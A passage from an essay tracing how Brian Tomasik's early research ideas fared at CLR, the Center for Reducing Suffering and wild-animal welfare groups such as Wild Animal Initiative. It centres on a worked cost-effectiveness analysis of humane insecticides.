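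SPIs are CLR's other main subject. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could make their systems more likely to use SPIs, and in April it published a new agenda. But CLR wrote in its *Summer Update 2026* that its very limited capacity was holding this work back. It had eight summer fellows that year, up from four, and only one of them worked on SPIs. By late 2026 its index of research had 140 entries going back to 2009, including 8 from 2025 and 15 from 2026. Nine of the 15 were about personas and six about SPIs.

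### What survived from the list

| Topic on the list | Score | Later work at FRI or CLR | In CLR's two main agendas in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled and uncontrolled AI | 10 | Fail-safe measures (2016); making AIs less spiteful (2023) | Yes, as research on malicious personas |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 8 | Bibliography (2016); essays on value and on whether moral truths exist (2017–2020) | No |
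| AI takeoff | 6 | Essays on the speed and timing of AI progress (2018–2021) | No |
| Anthropic reasoning | 4 | A model of aliens and why nobody has seen any (2022) | No |
| International cooperation | None | The 2020 agenda on conflict | Partly, as bargaining between AIs |

The fail-safe idea from the old list has lasted best. In 2023 CLR's researchers were asking almost the same question, namely which kinds of misaligned AI would be especially bad and whether people could prevent those kinds even if they failed to align AI in general. The unscored question about actions that remain good across many futures also survives, in work that CLR calls "strategic readiness". The broad comparison between controlled and uncontrolled AI has become less prominent, as have the topics of wild animals and suffering in physics.

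Tomasik clearly influenced the early institute, since he had a part in its funding and hiring, and he made the first attempt at the top question. Some evidence suggests that he also influenced the work on cooperation. In October 2013 he was already recommending that altruists encourage "positive-sum institutions", which benefit people with many different values, and FRI published essays on compromise and AI arms races that year. But Clifton's agenda had many other sources. Surrogate goals came from Oesterheld, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar, so people interested in these problems could evidently reach the same ideas without Tomasik. I have seen nothing that links him to the work on personas, beyond the general aim of preventing the worst outcomes.

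### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Much of what CLR dropped is on the agenda of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate group that Tomasik also advises. Several of its ethics questions match the old list almost word for word, including those about a day of torture for ten happy years and how to defend Fehige's theory. CRS also asks when AI takeoff might happen and whether alien civilisations might cause s-risks. It adds topics that FRI had barely touched, such as voting reform and how to keep sadistic people out of power. It refers readers to CLR for the details of conflict between AI systems.

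In *Brian Tomasik on charity*, Vasco Grilo (2024) reposted a June 2022 note in which Tomasik ranked CRS first for reducing suffering in the long run, with CLR close behind. Tomasik thought both did important work, but CRS needed the money more. He had applied the same test in 2009, when he asked charities what an extra $15,000 would change. The ranking reflected the two charities' finances in 2022 and does not show that he preferred CRS's research.

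He did not plan to give most of his own money to either. Research on the far future felt abstract to him, he found it hard to know whether it did more good than harm, and he did not want to feel that he might be wasting his life on "excessive speculation". He intended to support charities that improve animals' welfare in the present, and his favourite was the Humane Slaughter Association.

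## Wild animals and insects: the organisations and projects he proposed

Wild animals have become less prominent in CLR's research, but other organisations now work on them full-time. Tomasik offered seed money for such a group in 2009. He also published a list of smaller jobs for volunteers. He now calls the list a bit outdated and refers readers to Animal Ethics and Wild Animal Initiative for newer ideas.

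### What he asked volunteers to do

Tomasik's first proposal was to study the environmental choices that people and governments already make and find out which are better for wild animals. He thought food was a good place to start, because he had done only rudimentary research on which plant foods cause the least wild-animal suffering. He also outlined a survey to test whether animal-rights activism makes people more eager to preserve wilderness, and was willing to pay someone to run it.

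Tomasik also proposed writing to academics. He had asked entomologists how they would most and least like to be killed if they were insects, hoping the question would also make them think about the subject. About a third replied, and some gave him useful information. He later advised against emailing academics at random, because people interested in wild-animal welfare had become easier to find and a vague message looks like spam.

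He wanted writers to produce anything from blog posts to an article good enough for the *New York Times*. A journalist could introduce experts to the idea just by interviewing them. Lecturers could add readings to environmental ethics courses, and novelists could describe a minnow's short life and its death in a predator's mouth. In one of his plots, giant snakes hunted humans while even larger giants debated whether to intervene. But he admitted that the many existing films about monsters eating people didn't seem to have changed anyone's mind about predators.

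Tomasik also suggested opposing the use of live mice as food for pet snakes. He supposed that America had one mouse-eating reptile for every 100 of its 316 million people, that each ate 30 mice a year, and that half of the mice were fed live. That makes about 47 million live mice a year, though the number of reptiles and the share of live mice were both guesses. He doubted that a campaign would be especially effective, because there are no big processors to lobby as there are for chickens. He was more interested in the excuse that live feeding is natural and the snake needs to eat, which people also use to defend wild predators.

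People often asked him whether they should get a PhD in ecology first. He usually said no, because a lot of data was already published, the basic models were not difficult, and most people change their plans within a few years. He preferred to spend about 80 per cent of his time on whatever seemed most useful now and the rest on learning.

### Welfare biology and habitat loss

Welfare biology is the proposed scientific study of how well animals' lives go, especially in the wild. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng imagined it as a discipline like welfare economics. Ecologists already publish data on lifespans, population changes and causes of death. A welfare biologist would add an estimate of what those lives and deaths feel like.

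Frogs show how much depends on that estimate. A bullfrog can lay 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time. According to Persis Eskander, in *To Reduce Wild Animal Suffering We Need to Find Out*, about 6.4 per cent of frog eggs survive to become frogs and 0.1 per cent reach adulthood. So out of 10,000 eggs, 10 become adults and 9,990 die young. Suppose an adult's life is worth +100 and each early death −1. The total is 1,000 − 9,990 = −8,990. But if 9,000 of the young die as eggs, before they can feel anything, the total is 1,000 − 990 = +10. These values are invented, but with real ones the total would still depend on when a developing frog begins to feel, which nobody knows exactly.

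Tomasik thinks suffering probably outweighs happiness in the wild, particularly among small animals that have many young. If so, having fewer animals would reduce suffering, and the surest way to have fewer is to reduce the plant life they eat, so his conclusions often favour habitat loss. The first entry in a table in *Cost-Effectiveness Comparison for Different Ways to Reduce Insect Suffering* (Tomasik, 2016) is buying beef directly from Brazil, presumably because ranches there replace forest. He estimated very roughly that this prevents a million insect-years of suffering per dollar, and noted that most people would find the idea unacceptable. He also warned that his numbers could be wrong by a few orders of magnitude and that some of the projects might do harm.

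Many people value wilderness for its own sake, and he worries that ignoring this could harm peace and international cooperation. He therefore does not think activists should simply campaign against nature, and would rather look for policies that both sides can accept. Eskander's examples were lower irrigation subsidies and less use of fertiliser, which environmentalists might support for their own reasons.

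The same reasoning made him suspicious of much existing work for wild animals. Charities that protect wolves or coyotes preserve the predators' habitat, and their prey continue to die painfully. He also thought that killing large herbivores could increase suffering overall, because the herbivores might eat food that would otherwise support many more small, short-lived animals.

### The organisations

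The first of these organisations was Animal Ethics, which the EA Forum's *Animal Ethics* dates to 2012, though Tomasik says it did not exist before 2013. It argues that a being's species should not determine how much its suffering counts, and it promotes welfare biology among academics. Tomasik gave it small donations and used "we" when writing about its plans in 2014, but he did not call himself a founder. Animal Ethics has recently concentrated on Asia, with projects in India, China and Japan, including a course in Hindi on helping wild animals. It has also released a documentary, *Seantience*, and is making another about AI and animals.

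In June 2016, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) planned its own team, to be led by Tomasik, with up to three full-time posts (*Wild animal suffering research plans 2016*, 2016). It is unclear what happened to this team. A separate project, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, began under the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2016, according to the EA Forum, although the project gave its launch date as June 2017. The timing suggests a connection, but Tomasik was not one of the three part-time researchers in the project's 2017 review.

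In that review, Wild-Animal Suffering Research reported a $30,000 grant and papers on parasites, lethal population control and euthanasia for elderly elephants. Eskander, who directed the project, also won $6,400 to study how growing crops harms wild vertebrates in the United States, which is close to Tomasik's question about plant foods. She thought it was too early to campaign for large interventions. Treating sick animals, for example, might cause more starvation by leaving more animals to compete for the same food. By her generous estimate, 15 people were working on wild-animal suffering, with less than $250,000 a year between them.

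In January 2019 the project merged with Utility Farm, a group doing similar work, to form Wild Animal Initiative (WAI). WAI wants wild-animal welfare to become an ordinary academic field, so it does its own research and gives grants to university scientists. In its early years it emphasised what the subject had in common with ecology and conservation. That emphasis helped WAI recruit scientists, but it differs greatly from Tomasik's views on habitat loss. The clearest trace of his influence is a 2019 report on pest control, which cites three of his essays.

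By late 2025 Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) had funded 84 research teams, and its staff had published seven peer-reviewed articles. Open Philanthropy, which had provided more than half of WAI's budget, had stopped funding wild-animal welfare. WAI still aimed to spend $4.1 million in 2026, more than 16 times Eskander's figure for the whole field. With extra money, it hoped to start a competition for research on rodent contraceptives. The contraceptives could replace poisons that kill slowly and painfully, but pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that existing products work outside the laboratory.

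Wild Animal Initiative's *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* describes new grants for 2026 that lead in stages from basic research on a species to an intervention. Most of the projects WAI had funded had not yet published results. Critics on the forum objected that WAI had spent millions of dollars over seven years and could not point to any animals it had helped. A former employee replied that changes in farming affect vast numbers of wild animals, so without this research nobody can tell whether helping farmed animals does good overall. The former employee also hoped that rodent contraception would be ready for wide use in five to eight years. The reply gives a good reason to do the research, but the critics are right that nearly all of the benefit is still in the future. One possible exception is a project in which scientists are deworming wild mice.

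### Humane insecticides

Dickens's list of charities included humane insecticides, which Tomasik had already worked out in some detail. The proposal in Tomasik's *Humane Insecticides* (2007) would make the deaths easier without changing their number, so it avoids the question of whether the world should have more insects or fewer. To get a rough idea of the benefit, Tomasik imagined a charity that simply paid farmers the difference in price. Each dollar would then prevent

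*R* = *p* × *n* × *f* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *c*

units of suffering, where one unit is a death from the more painful chemical.

| Input | Tomasik's range | Average | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*: chance that insects feel pain | 0.002 to 0.6 | 0.11 | His own judgement |
| *n*: insects per hectare | Mostly 500,000 to 50 million | 24 million | An expert friend |
| *f*: share killed or badly hurt | Around 0.8 | 0.8 | The same friend, and a study of a sugar-cane pest |
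| 1 − *s*: reduction in pain | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.4 | Speculation |
| 1 ÷ *c*: hectares switched per dollar | 0.125 to 1 (an extra cost of $1 to $8 per hectare) | 0.30 | American crop budgets and several guesses |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.11 × 24 million × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.30, or about 250,000, which matches Tomasik's result. Forum users have quoted this as 250,000 painful deaths prevented per dollar, but the insects would still die. On these figures, a dollar would make death somewhat less painful for about 5.7 million insects. The 250,000 total is lower because it accounts for the pain that remains and the chance that insects feel nothing.

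The average is also much higher than a typical outcome, because a small chance of extremely dense insect populations raises it a lot. With every input at its median, the result is about 9,000 per dollar. Tomasik tried a 0.1 per cent chance that insects feel pain and got about 2,100. He later said he was somewhat sceptical of the original figure, which he had calculated before he appreciated the case for conservative estimates.

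He was sceptical partly because the formula leaves out the cost of finding a suitable chemical, recruiting farmers and checking that they use it. If the research cost $1 million and farmers used the chemical on 100,000 hectares, it would add $10 per hectare, more than the subsidy. It would add about two cents per hectare if spread over the 45 million hectares that American farmers treated with insecticides in 2017. Research therefore makes sense only if many farmers eventually use the result.

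#### Can insects feel pain, and which chemicals hurt less?

Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) looked into both questions. *Humane insecticides* (February 2019) reported that WAI's researchers had built a database of 255 insecticides and reviewed the literature on insect pain. The evidence on pain was mixed. Mantises may carry on as normal after losing a limb, which suggests that they feel little. But some insects learn to avoid heat or electric shocks, and they put escape ahead of feeding and mating. Reflexes could explain some of this behaviour, though probably not the more complex kinds. WAI concluded that insect pain was possible and that the number of insects was large enough to justify more work.

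There was much less evidence on how painful each chemical is. In 2011 Tomasik had asked the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood to rank methods of pest control. Lockwood thought keeping insects away from crops was kindest. He put nerve poisons in the middle, above chemicals that disrupt growth, and put parasites last. He called the ranking "very soft". Tomasik disagreed about predators, which Lockwood had placed above nerve poisons.

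In December 2019 WAI finished its project with a report, *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare*. WAI tentatively preferred nerve poisons too, because they kill within minutes or hours, while growth disruptors and Bt toxins, which destroy the gut, take days or weeks. But it did not recommend any particular product, because there was very little research on how poisoned insects behave or how long they take to die.

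The report's findings are also a problem for Tomasik's proposal. In 2012 the two most used insecticides on American farms, chlorpyrifos and acephate, were both organophosphates, which are nerve poisons, so many farmers were already using the faster-acting kind. But organophosphates' share of American insecticide use fell from 71 per cent in 2000 to 33 per cent in 2012, probably because of stricter regulation, and several states were banning chlorpyrifos, which researchers have linked to brain damage in children. A campaign to bring such chemicals back for the sake of insects would get little support.

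#### Would farmers switch, and could it backfire?

Lockwood thought that many people might choose a humane product if it cost no more than the alternative, and suggested that the Humane Society could rate or endorse products. Tomasik's subsidy is meant for humane products that do cost more. But it covers only the difference in price, and a farmer might want more for the trouble of switching and the risk to the crop. WAI also expected that it would be hard to persuade people who doubted that insects could feel.

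Grilo (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of paying farmers to use more humane pesticides*, used Tomasik's figures for insect numbers and costs, and so started with the same 5.7 million insects per dollar. For the pain, he relied on a guess by Abraham Rowe, who had researched human effects on invertebrates. Rowe thought that switching from Bt toxins or growth disruptors to organophosphates would spare each insect one to two days of suffering. Grilo halved the midpoint to allow for harm to other insects, which left 0.75 days. He assumed that this pain was ten times as intense as the best possible life is good, and that a year of such a life for an insect was worth 0.002 years of healthy human life:

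5.74 million × (0.75 ÷ 365) × 10 × 0.002 ≈ 236 healthy human years per dollar

By his estimates, that is about 24,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities and 51 times as cost-effective as campaigns against cages for hens. He thought the result could easily be wrong by a few orders of magnitude. The result also doesn't confirm Tomasik's estimate, since the number of insects and the price both come from Tomasik.

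Doubts about insect pain can reduce the estimated benefit, but side effects could make the switch harmful overall. A commenter, Katrina Loewy, pointed out that pesticides differ widely in their effects on other wildlife, including painful effects that do not kill. Grilo replied that his discount of one half could represent anything from −0.5 to 1.5 times the original benefit. If every value in that range is equally likely, the switch has a 25 per cent chance of doing more harm than good.

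Tomasik worried instead that a gentler chemical might spare more of the insects that farmers are not trying to kill, and that these could have many young that die painfully. For example, if a new chemical halves the pain of 1,000 deaths, that is equivalent to preventing 500 of them. But if it also spares 20 females that each lay 50 eggs, and nearly all of the young die as painfully as insects killed by the old chemical, it adds nearly 1,000 painful deaths. He therefore wanted the replacement to be equally lethal to every species. He also feared that people would take "humane insecticides" as an argument for using less insecticide, when he thought that insecticides might prevent more suffering than they cause.

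Other people see fewer insect deaths as an advantage. *A database of near term interventions for wild animals* includes a method that uses artificial scents to stop rice pests from finding mates. In Indonesia, farmers using it sprayed 40 to 56 per cent less often. Tomasik objects to such methods because they leave all the other insects in the field alive.

#### Who has carried the idea forward

There has been some research on humane pesticides, although a later post on the EA Forum claimed that there had been none and that nobody had funded them. Besides WAI's work in 2019, its researcher Simon Eckerström Liedholm was writing a new report on insecticides and insect welfare in October 2025, according to Wild Animal Initiative's *Evolving alongside the field* (2025). In June 2026, Wild Animal Initiative's *Our researchers* still listed a project on insect control in farming among his current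 work. This is desk research, however, and WAI's grants for invertebrates have gone almost entirely to measuring welfare. There is no sign that anyone has developed a humane insecticide or paid a farmer to use one. Someone replied to the EA Forum post that an organisation that was not yet public was working on the problem and hiring.

In Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik wrote that he felt less urgency about putting his proposals into practice because "if my ideas are good, others will carry them forward." Others have carried this one forward slowly. An organisation first paid researchers to look into it about ten years after he wrote about it, and after almost twenty years the work has produced only reports and estimates. Even a very good idea of this kind could stall, because insects can't pay for the research and farmers have little reason to. The attention it has received doesn't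 prove that the idea is good, since Dickens only linked to Tomasik's essay and Grilo reused its numbers.
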